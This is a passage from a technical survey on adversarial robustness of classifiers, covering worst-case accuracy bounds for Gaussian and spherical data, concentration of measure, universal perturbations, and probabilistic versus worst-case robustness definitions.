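Kumano proves that the last figure in the table is the highest that any classifier, linear or not, can reach on these data. The proof uses an attack that doesn't depend on the classifier. It shifts every +1 example by −τh and every −1 example by +τh, where h is the vector of robust weights. The definition of τ makes each shift exactly δ long, so the shifts are allowed. The shifted examples form two Gaussian clusters with the same noise as before but closer centres, and a standard result gives the highest clean accuracy any classifier can have on them. A classifier's robust accuracy on the original data can't exceed its clean accuracy on the shifted data, so it can't exceed this limit either. The linear classifier with weights h reaches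 the limit. Kumano credits closely related results to Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) and Dan and colleagues (2020).

When the noise is equal, the limit simplifies to Φ((‖μ‖ − δ)/σ). The curve for w = μ is therefore the best possible at every radius up to 2.

### The formula in a 2026 experiment

Kumano uses these formulas to study a simplified transformer. The transformer receives labelled examples from two Gaussian clusters, followed by a new input to classify. Its attention is linear, so its score is a linear function of the new input, with weights that depend on the examples. The worst perturbation of the new input therefore has the closed form given above, and the measured robust accuracies don't depend on how well an attack searches.

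The inputs have 100 coordinates, and ten of them carry information about the label. The means of these ten run from 0.1 to 1, and the coordinates with larger means are also noisier. The radius is 0.8. With 1,000 labelled examples in each list, standard training gave a clean accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 45.1%, while adversarial training gave 94.0% and 77.6%. The robust accuracy for standard training is unreliable because it had a standard deviation of 13 points across five runs, but even a run well above the average would fall short of 77.6%.

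The formulas also give the best possible accuracies for these data, about 99.3% clean and 78% robust. The adversarially trained model is therefore close to the most robust classifier possible. Its clean accuracy is lower because the most robust classifier also has lower clean accuracy, and this would remain true with unlimited data, as Kumano also proves.

### A limit that depends only on clean accuracy

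The limit for two clusters depends on the positions of both class centres. A different argument requires only one cluster and the fraction of it that a classifier labels correctly.

It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how fast a set grows when it is expanded in all directions. Let A be any set with probability p under the standard Gaussian distribution, and let A_r be the set of all points within distance r of A. Then

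P(A_r) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. Equality holds when A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Among all sets of a given probability, half-spaces therefore grow the slowest. Any other shape, such as a ball or a scattering of small pockets, takes in at least as much probability when it expands. Randomized smoothing, a method of certifying classifiers, rests on a related fact.

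To apply this to a classifier, take the +1 cluster and let a be the classifier's clean accuracy on it. The wrong region for +1 then has probability 1 − a. An example fails the robust test when it lies within δ of that region, which is a distance of δ/σ in units of the noise. By the inequality, this happens with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) + δ/σ). Subtracting from 1 and using the symmetry of Φ gives

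robust accuracy ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − δ/σ )

The same bound holds for the −1 cluster, using that cluster's clean accuracy. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works or how it was trained, so the bound applies to neural networks of any size.

Linear classifiers reach the bound exactly, because their wrong regions are half-spaces. With the line images, by contrast, a linear classifier was fragile and a quadratic one nearly optimal, because each class consisted of five isolated points and a curved boundary could pass between them at a distance. A Gaussian cloud has no such gaps, so a boundary that curves away from one part of the cloud comes closer to another.

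At a clean accuracy of 99.9%, Φ⁻¹(a) is 3.09, so a perturbation of length 3.09σ is enough to reduce robust accuracy to 50% or less. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise in each input is about 55σ long, so the perturbation is less than 6% of the noise's length.

| Clean accuracy on the class | Radius leaving at most 50% | Radius leaving at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33σ | 4.65σ |
| 99.9% | 3.09σ | 5.42σ |
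| 99.9999% | 4.75σ | 7.08σ |
| All but one in a billion | 6.00σ | 8.32σ |

This radius grows slowly as the error falls. Reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a billion slightly less than doubles the largest radius at which half the examples can remain correctly classified under every allowed perturbation.

The bound applies to each class separately, not to overall accuracy. A constant classifier has an overall clean accuracy of 50% and a robust accuracy of 50% at every radius, but putting 50% into the formula with δ = σ would give a limit of 15.9%. The bound does hold within each class. The classifier is right on all of one class, where the limit is 100%, and wrong on all of the other, where the limit is 0%.

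A similar argument applies to perturbations that change a classifier's label, whether or not the new label is wrong. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that the data come from a generator, a function that maps random Gaussian vectors to images. If the generator is L-Lipschitz and a classifier assigns its two labels equally often, at least 95% of the images lie within 2L of an image that gets the other label. If the Gaussian vectors have d coordinates and the images are scaled to have the same average length as those vectors, that average is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and d = 100, a perturbation of length 2L is about a fifth as long as a typical image.

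This result applies even to a classifier that is never wrong, because it doesn't depend on the true label. It also applies to people, if a person's judgement counts as a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, then no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can be a correct model of natural images.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In 2018, it was still unclear whether trained networks would come close to such limits. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) examined this on data simple enough to make every error unmistakable. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere the point is on.

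They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors with an attack that moves a point along its own sphere, so the true label can't change. The attack found errors close to typical inputs. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

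The figure of 0.18 covers only perturbations that stay on the sphere, whereas robust accuracy also allows perturbations that leave it. When those are allowed, no classifier can protect both spheres beyond a radius of 0.15, half the gap between them. The 0.18 is therefore not evidence that the network was less robust than it could have been. But the result shows that a network with no errors in 20 million tests can have errors near most of its inputs, which no realistic amount of random testing would have revealed.

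A second network, whose hidden units square their inputs, shows how this happens. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with 500 axes. Each axis has a coefficient, and the network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of the coefficients were outside this range. A typical point has a small component along every axis, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attack moves the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range, where the errors no longer cancel. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the range.

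In another run, Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients to correct values and then continued training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points can lower the average loss even if it introduces errors on points that random sampling hardly ever produces.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit for every classifier. If a classifier is right on a share p ≥ 1/2 of the inner sphere, the average distance to error along the sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. This closely resembles the Gaussian limit because, in high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. Spherical caps, the pieces that a flat cut removes from a sphere, take the place of half-spaces. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019)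 also notes that an error set in the shape of a cap grows more slowly than any other of the same size.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million limits it to about 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to compare with this limit, using three designs and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Each network's measured distance was close to the limit for its error rate. Since attacks can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be somewhat smaller. The comparison omits the most accurate networks because a million test points were too few to measure their error rates.

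For these data, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that only a lower error rate could make a network much more robust. A lower error rate is attainable, though. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links points closer together than a threshold. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about 1.41r apart, so a suitable threshold links all points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. The paper argues that a modest number of training points is then enough to train a classifier that makes almost no errors, with or without an attack. The limit doesn't rule out such a classifier, because it places no restriction on robustness when the error rate is zero.

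### From spheres and Gaussians to concentrated data

The Gaussian distribution and the sphere share a property called concentration, which means that almost all the probability lies in or near any set that has at least half of it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that this property alone is enough to limit robustness.

They define a function α(b), the largest probability that can lie further than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. Concentrated distributions are those for which α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The theorem has two steps:

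- If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
- After a further distance b₂, at most a share α(b₂) of the inputs remains out of reach.

To prove the first step, suppose that at most half of the inputs lie within b₁ of an error. The other inputs form a set of probability at least 1/2, so at most α(b₁) of the distribution lies further than b₁ from that set. The errors have probability greater than α(b₁), so at least one of them lies within b₁ of the set. This is a contradiction, because every input in the set is further than b₁ from every error. The inputs within b₁ of an error therefore make up more than half of the distribution, and the second step follows from the definition of α.

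For Gaussian noise, α(b) is Φ(−b/σ). An error rate just above 0.1% then gives b₁ = 3.09σ, and reaching all but 1% of the distribution adds 2.33σ. These radii match the table above, so the general theorem is no weaker in the Gaussian case. For many other distributions the exact constants are unknown, but a rough upper bound on α is enough.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list several families of distributions for which α(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²d), with constants k₁ and k₂ that don't depend on the dimension. These families include points spread evenly over a cube or a ball, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. In all of them, a classifier with a fixed error rate has errors within a distance of order 1/√d of nearly every input. They count a decision as an error when it differs from the true label of the perturbed point, but the proof works for any set of unwanted points, including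 the region where the classifier's decision differs from a given label.

### Whether images are concentrated

The theorem applies to photographs only if their distribution is concentrated, a question Mahloujifar and colleagues left open. There are good reasons to doubt that images vary like noise of equal size in thousands of directions.

The critical radius would no longer be small compared with the noise if the noise were confined to a few directions. When the noise is unequal across directions, the bound still holds if σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction, because such a cloud is a stretched copy of a standard one, and the stretching lengthens no distance by more than a factor of σ. Suppose that images have 3,072 coordinates but vary in only ten directions, with standard deviation σ in each. The noise then has a typical length of about 3.2σ instead of 55σ. At a clean accuracy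 of 99.9%, the critical radius is still 3.09σ, which is nearly the typical length of the noise.

The line images are an extreme case with no concentration. Suppose a classifier gets one of the ten wrong and otherwise compares distances as before. The other nine remain correct under every perturbation shorter than 1.42, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy of 90% up to that radius. An error on one image doesn't affect the others because the distribution has no images between them.

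Classes can be well separated even when each one is highly concentrated. The two spheres are separated by 0.3, but each is so concentrated that a classifier with a 1% error rate on one sphere still has errors close to most of that sphere's points. Separation alone therefore doesn't answer the limits, though it is a common reply to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, citing measurements by Yang and colleagues, say that the classes are well separated in many tasks that call for robustness.

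More direct evidence comes from comparing networks on the same images. If concentration were the main cause of fragility, robust accuracy would be limited by clean accuracy, and the more accurate of two networks would have the higher limit. Kumano also trained ordinary transformers to tell apart pairs of image classes that they had not seen in training, working with a compressed version of each image:

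| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a network with a 33% error rate reached a robust accuracy of 52.8%. Any upper limit that concentration sets on robust accuracy at that error rate must therefore be at least 52.8%, and it can only be higher for a network with fewer errors. The standard network had fewer errors but reached only 27.6%, so its error rate can't explain the shortfall. The robust accuracies were measured with attacks, so the true values may be lower. They are also averages over many pairs of classes, to which the argument applies only loosely. But the differences of 25 and 39 points are large, and in both cases the network with more errors was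 more robust, whereas Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres that robustness improved only as the error rate fell.

The results fit the example of the precise and strong features better. In that example too, the classifier with higher clean accuracy was far below the limit, because it relied on a feature that separated the classes by a short distance.

Even without concentration, a robust classifier may be harder to learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study data that some linear classifier separates with perfect robust accuracy at the chosen radius. With n training examples, a standard method that maximises the distance to the boundary has an expected clean error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension. But every learning method has an expected robust error of at least order d/n on some data of this kind. In 3,072 dimensions, that can mean thousands of times as many examples for the same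 error rate. When the gap between the classes is clearly wider than the radius requires, they give a method with a robust error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension.

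## What changes when the quantifiers are moved

Robust accuracy puts "for every ρ" inside the probability, so we first draw an example and then check every point in the ball around it. Moving or weakening this quantifier gives other quantities, several of which have similar names. They differ in who or what picks the perturbation and how much is known about the example at that point.

### Six accuracies

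- Clean accuracy is P( sgn(f(x)) = y ). Nothing is added to the input.
- Random-perturbation accuracy is P( sgn(f(x + ρ)) = y ), where ρ comes from a fixed distribution on the ball and is independent of x and y.
- Probabilistic robust accuracy at tolerance τ is P( P_ρ( sgn(f(x + ρ)) = y ) ≥ 1 − τ ). The inner probability is over random perturbations of one example, and the outer one is over examples. An example counts if at least a share 1 − τ of its perturbations get the right decision.
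- Fixed-perturbation accuracy is the minimum over ρ of P( sgn(f(x + ρ)) = y ). An adversary picks one vector, which is then added to every input.
- Per-label accuracy is the minimum over pairs (ρ₊, ρ₋) of P( sgn(f(x + ρ_y)) = y ). The adversary picks two vectors, one for each label.
- Robust accuracy is P( sgn(f(x + ρ)) = y for every ρ ), so a different ρ can spoil each example.

In the last four, every ρ has length at most δ. Strictly, "minimum" should be "infimum", because the lowest value may be approached but never reached. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) studies the second quantity in terms of errors. The third comes from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), where ρ denotes the tolerance.

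### Which are ordered and which are not

For every classifier and every data distribution,

robust ≤ per-label ≤ fixed-perturbation ≤ clean

fixed-perturbation ≤ random-perturbation

robust ≤ probabilistic

An example that is classified correctly at every ρ is also classified correctly at whichever ρ the adversary assigns to its label, which gives the first inequality. The adversary can assign the same vector to both labels, so the minimum over all pairs is at most the minimum over single vectors. The zero vector is one of the single vectors, so the fixed-perturbation minimum is at most the clean accuracy. Random-perturbation accuracy is the average over ρ of the accuracy at each ρ, so it is at least the fixed-perturbation minimum. An example that is classified correctly at all perturbations is also classified correctly at a share of at least 1 − τ of them.

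Random-perturbation accuracy can be higher than clean accuracy. In the four-point example from the start, with f(x) = x, suppose ρ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The points 1 and −1 are always classified correctly. The point 0.3 is classified correctly 80% of the time. The point 0.1, which is misclassified without noise, is classified correctly 40% of the time, when the noise moves it to zero or below. The average is 80%, compared with a clean accuracy of 75%.

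Trained networks can also be more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Robey and colleagues tested ten training methods on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with noise of up to 8/255 in each coordinate. A network trained with a fast one-step form of adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 80.7% and an average accuracy of 85.6% on noisy images.

Probabilistic accuracy is always at least robust accuracy, but it has no fixed order relative to the others. For example, suppose the score is 2.25 − x², which is positive between −1.5 and 1.5, and the data are the points −1 and 1, both labelled +1. If the perturbation ρ is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, each point is misclassified for about 8% of perturbations. This happens to −1 when ρ is below −0.5 and to 1 when ρ is above 0.5, so no single ρ causes both to be misclassified.

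| Accuracy | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean | 100% |
| Random-perturbation | 91.7% |
| Probabilistic, τ = 10% | 100% |
| Probabilistic, τ = 1% | 0% |
| Fixed-perturbation | 50% |
| Per-label | 50% |
| Robust | 0% |

Probabilistic accuracy can be above random-perturbation accuracy or below per-label accuracy, depending on τ. But it is at most random-perturbation accuracy divided by 1 − τ, because if probabilistic accuracy is p, the examples that pass at tolerance τ contribute at least p(1 − τ) to random-perturbation accuracy.

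Probabilistic accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, because a misclassified input still counts as correct if the classifier is right on nearly all of its neighbours. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, rule this out by also requiring the decision at x itself to be correct.

### All six for two Gaussian clusters

These quantities take clearly different values for the two clusters from the last section. Let the class centres be ±μ with ‖μ‖ = 2, let the noise have σ = 1 in each of d = 1,000 dimensions, and let f(x) = μ·x. The radius is δ = 2, and random perturbations are uniform on the sphere of that radius. The values below were calculated for this report.

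| Accuracy | What the choice of ρ can use | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | no perturbation | 97.7% |
| Random-perturbation | nothing | 97.7% |
| Probabilistic, τ = 1% | nothing | 96.8% |
| Fixed-perturbation | the classifier and the distribution | 75.0% |
| Per-label | also the label | 50.0% |
| Robust | also the input | 50.0% |

The margin of an example is y μ·x/‖μ‖, its signed distance to the boundary, which is negative if the decision is wrong. Margins here are Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so clean accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%. A perturbation ρ adds y μ·ρ/‖μ‖ to the margin, so only the component of ρ along μ changes the margin.

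In 1,000 dimensions, the component of a random ρ of length 2 along μ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2/√1000 ≈ 0.063. This raises the variance of the margin from 1 to 1.004, so accuracy is Φ(2/√1.004), about 0.02 percentage points lower than without noise.

Only 1% of random perturbations have a component in the harmful direction larger than 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.147. An example therefore meets the 99% criterion if its margin is at least 0.147, which has probability Φ(1.853) = 96.8%.

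The worst single vector is parallel to μ, in either direction. If ρ = −μ, every +1 example loses 2 from its margin and every −1 example gains 2. Accuracy falls to Φ(0) = 50% on the +1 class and rises to Φ(4) = 99.997% on the −1 class, for an average of 75.0%. A longer vector would bring the average closer to 50% but never below it, because accuracy on the class that gains margin only increases.

An adversary who knows the label can shift every input by −yμ, as in the last section. Every margin then drops by 2, and accuracy is 50% on both classes.

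Also knowing the input doesn't help this adversary, because the worst perturbation of a linear score depends on the label but not on x. With the pixel-summing classifier for the line images, for example, darkening all ten images by 0.03 per pixel makes it misclassify the five vertical ones, while darkening the vertical images and brightening the horizontal ones makes it misclassify all ten. With a curved boundary, the nearest error can lie in a different direction for each input, as it did for the points −1 and 1 above, and then knowing the label isn't enough to find it.

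### Why random noise does so little harm

In the table, a random perturbation costs almost nothing, while a chosen one of the same length costs nearly 48 points. Fawzi and colleagues proved how this gap grows with the dimension. For each input, they take the largest radius at which a random perturbation of exactly that length changes the decision with probability at most ε. They average this radius over the data and compare it with the average distance to the boundary. For any linear classifier and any ε between 0 and 1/12, the ratio of the two lies between

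√d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε)

At ε = 1%, these limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. For the pixel-summing classifier on images with 2,500 pixels, random noise therefore has to be at least 15 times as long as the worst perturbation to change 1% of decisions. The true factor, calculated directly as for the clusters, is about √2500/2.33 ≈ 21.

The √d arises because a vector of length η in a random direction has a typical component of η/√d along any one direction, including the one that leads to the boundary. The worst perturbation points in that direction, so its component there is η.

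At ε = 0, no random perturbation, however rare, may change the decision, so the allowed radius shrinks to the distance to the boundary and the factor disappears. Nearly all the difference between random and worst-case robustness therefore comes from tolerating a small share of failures.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the gap on their handwritten 4s and 5s, using 500 random draws per image and ε = 1%. The average worst-case length was 0.08 for a linear support vector machine, and the average random length was 0.97. The two lengths were 0.19 and 2.15 for a quadratic version, and 0.24 and 2.51 for a cubic one. The random length was therefore about ten to twelve times the worst-case length for all three. The images have length 1, so on average the quadratic classifier kept its decision under random noise more than twice as long as the image.

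The factor depends on the kind of noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that for Gaussian noise scaled to a mean squared length of 1, the factor is, up to constants, one divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the weight vector. Noise that is equal in all directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d along each of them, so the factor is again √d. Noise entirely along the weight vector would give a factor of about 1. Sensor errors that line up with something the classifier relies on can therefore do far more damage than errors of the same size spread equally over all directions.

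Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat around each input's closest error, meaning that the boundary there fits between two parallel planes. They cite evidence that cross-sections of deep networks' boundaries along random directions are close to flat, and their predictions of noise robustness were accurate in their experiments on image networks.

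If the boundary isn't flat, the factor can be almost anything. If the correct region is a small ball centred on x, the distance to an error is the same in every direction, so random noise is as harmful as chosen noise. If the wrong region is a small pocket near x, random noise may miss it at every length. Fawzi and colleagues encountered this second case with another type of support vector machine, and omitted its random robustness because it could be infinite for one of the classes.

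A test with many random perturbations can find no failures even though the ball contains a misclassified point. For a +1 example with margin 1 in the two clusters, a perturbation of length 2 along −μ moves it well past the boundary. But a random perturbation of the same length causes an error only if it points within 60 degrees of −μ, and in 1,000 dimensions the probability of that is less than one in 10⁶⁰.

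Like this example, about 45% of all examples from the clusters have a misclassified point in the ball but fail at fewer than one in a million random perturbations. If n random trials produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. This bound is above zero for any finite n, but robust accuracy requires no failures at all.

### One perturbation for every image

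Fixed-perturbation accuracy became a research subject of its own with *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016). The paper showed that, for the best image networks of the time, adding the same small vector to natural images would change the network's decision with high probability. Earlier attacks had computed a new perturbation for each image.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) states the two conditions in their definition. The vector's length must stay below a set limit, and the fooling rate, the share of images whose classification changes, must reach a set level. To build such a vector, they extended a method that pushes one image at a time over the boundary of its class.

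*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that the perturbations worked under limits on Euclidean length as well as on the largest coordinate. It puts the distortion at about 4% of the image, which is often barely visible, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the perturbations "quasi-imperceptible". *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that around 2,000 training images were enough to reach a fooling rate of at least 50%, and describes a later method that needed no images.

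The fooling rate counts changed decisions regardless of the true label, so it need not equal one minus fixed-perturbation accuracy. An input classified correctly after the perturbation either kept its decision or was misclassified before. Fixed-perturbation accuracy is therefore at most the share of unchanged decisions plus the clean error rate. For example, with a fooling rate of 50% and a clean error rate of 20%, it is at most 70%.

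In the two-cluster example, a single vector could never push accuracy below 50%, because it helped one class as much as it hurt the other. With hundreds of classes, accuracy can fall much lower. If a single vector moves every image into the region of one class, only the images of that class are classified correctly.

Because one vector works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the networks' decision boundaries around different images are geometrically correlated. If each image's nearest errors lay in an unrelated direction, a vector that fooled a network on one image would act like random noise on the others, and by the √d argument it would mostly fail. The vectors also transferred well to other networks, especially ones of similar design, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

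These results are a decade old and concern networks without defences, but they still show that an adversary doesn't have to see an image before choosing how to alter it.

### A rule instead of a vector

Moving the minimum from inside the probability to outside usually changes the value. Robust accuracy takes the worst ρ for each example and then averages, whereas fixed-perturbation accuracy averages first and takes the worst ρ afterwards. The two become equal again if the adversary chooses a rule instead of a vector. Let r be a function that assigns a perturbation r(x, y) of length at most δ to every example. Then

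robust accuracy = minimum over all rules r of P( sgn(f(x + r(x, y))) = y )

If the classifier is right on an example at every ρ, it is right at r(x, y), so accuracy under any rule is at least robust accuracy. The worst rule picks a harmful perturbation whenever the ball contains one and zero otherwise. Under this rule, the classifier is right on an example only if no harmful perturbation exists, so the accuracy equals robust accuracy. Attacks on networks approximate this rule, so the accuracy they measure can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

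Restricting what the rule can depend on gives the other quantities. If it can depend only on y, the result is per-label accuracy, and if it can depend on neither x nor y, the result is fixed-perturbation accuracy.

The construction of the worst rule assumes that we can pick one harmful perturbation at each of infinitely many inputs, from possibly infinitely many options, so that the resulting rule is regular enough for the probability on the right to exist. Pydi and Jog prove that this is possible whenever the set of inputs labelled +1 is a Borel set, which is true of any classifier used in practice. They use a separate function of x for each label, which amounts to the rule r(x, y), and show that some such pair of functions attains the worst error exactly.

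Robust accuracy is provably the same if the adversary instead replaces the distribution of each class with one that can be reached without moving any probability mass farther than δ. The adversary also gains nothing by drawing ρ at random from a distribution that depends on x and y, because the average accuracy over perturbations is never lower than the accuracy under the worst one.

When a general loss replaces the count of errors, the conditions are stronger. Pydi and Jog show that the rule version agrees with the worst-case version if the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that its value at a point can jump above the values nearby but not below them.

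The order in which the classifier and the adversary's attack are chosen can also be swapped. In robust accuracy, the classifier is fixed first and the adversary responds to it. If the adversary had to alter the distributions first, the best classifier could be chosen for the altered distributions, which in general favours the classifier. However, Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space there is a pair of choices, one for each side, that neither side can improve on, so the order doesn't change the best achievable accuracy. The two clusters at δ = 2 are an example. Shifting both centres to the origin limits every classifier to 50%, and the linear classifier reaches 50% against every adversary.

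### Perturbed sets without a probability

An example fails the robust test when x is within δ of a point in the wrong region for its label. To compute robust accuracy, we therefore need the probability of the set formed by putting a closed ball of radius δ around each point of that region. This probability may be undefined, because a probability distribution doesn't assign a probability to every set.

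Probabilities are usually defined on the Borel sets, which are the sets that can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that, for every positive radius, some Borel set expands by that radius to a set that isn't Borel. This can happen because the expansion is a union of uncountably many balls, and only countable unions of Borel sets are guaranteed to be Borel. A classifier with such a Borel set as a decision region would have an ordinary clean accuracy, but the formula for its robust accuracy would contain an undefined probability.

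There are two ways to fix the problem without changing the formula. The first works because the expansion of a Borel set is always analytic, meaning it is a continuous image of a Borel set, and any probability distribution extends in exactly one way to a larger collection that includes the analytic sets. The second, in d-dimensional space, is to work with Lebesgue-measurable sets, which have a well-defined volume. Adding two such sets point by point can produce a set without a well-defined volume, but Pydi and Jog prove that this never happens when one of them is a ball. Their proof shows that the expansion by open balls and the set of all points at distance at most δ differ by a set of volume zero, and the expansion by closed balls lies between them.

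Robust accuracy is always well defined for a classifier that thresholds a continuous score, as standard neural networks do. The set of misclassified inputs is closed for the label +1 and open for −1. In d-dimensional space, expanding a closed set by closed balls gives a closed set. Expanding an open set gives a union of shifted copies of it, which is also open. Both expanded sets are therefore Borel, so their probabilities are defined.

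### "Most" instead of "every"

Robey and colleagues argue that a classifier should be correct under most perturbations rather than all of them. They assume that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. They base their case on clean performance, the number of training examples needed, and experiments.

The first rests on the same two Gaussian clusters. With random perturbations uniform in the ball, they calculate the best linear classifier for each tolerance. For any fixed τ above zero, the difference between its error under the probabilistic test and the lowest possible clean error shrinks like 1/√d. At τ = 0 it doesn't shrink. The example above behaves as they predict:

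| Dimension | Probabilistic accuracy, τ = 1% | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 93.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 96.8% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 97.6% | 50% |

(These values use perturbations on the sphere. In high dimensions the ball gives nearly the same result, because in 1,000 dimensions more than 99.99% of its volume lies within 1% of the surface.)

It is less clear that this is good news. When the two classes are equally common, Robey and colleagues' formula gives the same decisions at every tolerance, including zero, so the classifier gives up no clean accuracy to be robust. Only the test changes down the table, and in high dimensions it becomes so easy that passing it means little more than being right at x.

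The precise feature from the last section shows this. A classifier that used only that feature had a robust accuracy of 0.00003% at δ = 1. If the data had 998 more coordinates that the classifier ignored, its probabilistic accuracy at τ = 1% would be about 99.999%.

Robey and colleagues' second reason is that worst-case learning can need more examples than learning at a small tolerance. For any small tolerance τ₀, they construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/τ₀), while learning at tolerance τ₀ needs only a constant number. For τ₀ of one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The gap grows without limit as τ₀ shrinks, but the family has to be built for the chosen τ₀, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks behave this way. They also cite a known result that some families can't be learned at all in the worst-case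 sense.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth make a related argument for random-perturbation accuracy. Their upper bounds on the gap between training and test error grow with the logarithm of the network's size for random perturbations, and with its square root for worst-case ones. They cite an earlier CIFAR-10 result in which a network's accuracy under attack was 97% on its training images but only 47% on new ones.

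The third reason is experimental. Robey and colleagues propose a training method, PRL, that draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst share of them. It needs no search for the single worst perturbation, so it costs much less than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with each coordinate of the perturbation limited to 8/255, they compared it with nine other methods. Three of the ten are enough to see the pattern:

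| Training | Clean | Random perturbations | Probabilistic, τ = 1% | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| DALE (adversarial) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| PRL | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

PRL scores highest of the ten methods on its own criterion, nearly six points above DALE, and loses almost no clean accuracy. Training on randomly perturbed images in the ordinary way scored only 79.2% on that criterion, the same as standard training. So PRL does improve something that clean accuracy doesn't measure.

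The last column shows accuracy when an adversary chooses the perturbation instead of sampling it at random. The PRL network was right on fewer than one image in a hundred, which is worse than standard training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PRL and three of the adversarially trained networks had probabilistic accuracies within a point of each other at τ = 1%, at about 98% to 98.5%, but under attack PRL got 26% and the other three got between 94% and 95%.

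Lowering τ would help in principle, but the τ needed can be too small to check by sampling. In the 1,000-dimensional clusters, rejecting examples with a margin below 1, half the radius, would require τ below 10⁻⁶⁰. Even at τ = 1%, sampling error matters. With 100 random draws per image, an image that fails at 2% of perturbations shows at most one failure about 40% of the time, and so appears to pass. In training, however, Robey and colleagues found that a smaller tolerance raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy.

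Zhang and Sun prove that a classifier that is optimal in the probabilistic sense is also right throughout some smaller neighbourhood of every input that passes the probabilistic test. In the clusters, an example passes at δ = 2 and τ = 1% if its margin is at least 0.147, so passing guarantees full robustness only out to about 7% of the radius. Zhang and Sun also prove that the highest probabilistic accuracy any classifier can reach rises with τ, and that τ must be below one half for the definition to make sense. Tolerances in the work they cite range from 1% to 50%.

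The appropriate quantity depends on where the perturbations come from. Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. One network might be right at every perturbation for 80% of patients but often fail under ordinary noise for the other 20%. Another might be right under 95% of random perturbations overall, but right at every perturbation for far fewer patients. If nobody is tampering with the scans, the second network would misdiagnose fewer people, although its robust accuracy is lower. The first network would be the better choice if someone were altering scans on purpose, for example to commit insurance fraud. Wang, Webb and Rainforth say that their measure complements the worst-case one and doesn't replace it.

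Some situations combine the two, as when an adversary alters the input and noise is then added. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, define an error for these situations in which the adversary picks one of several distributions for each example and the perturbed input is drawn at random from it. With a single distribution per example, this is random-perturbation error. It becomes robust error if every point of the ball has its own distribution, which puts all its probability on that point. They prove that with k distributions per example, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of k. This result doesn't apply directly to "every ρ", where k is infinite, but they extend it to infinite families in which a limited number of distributions can represent the rest.

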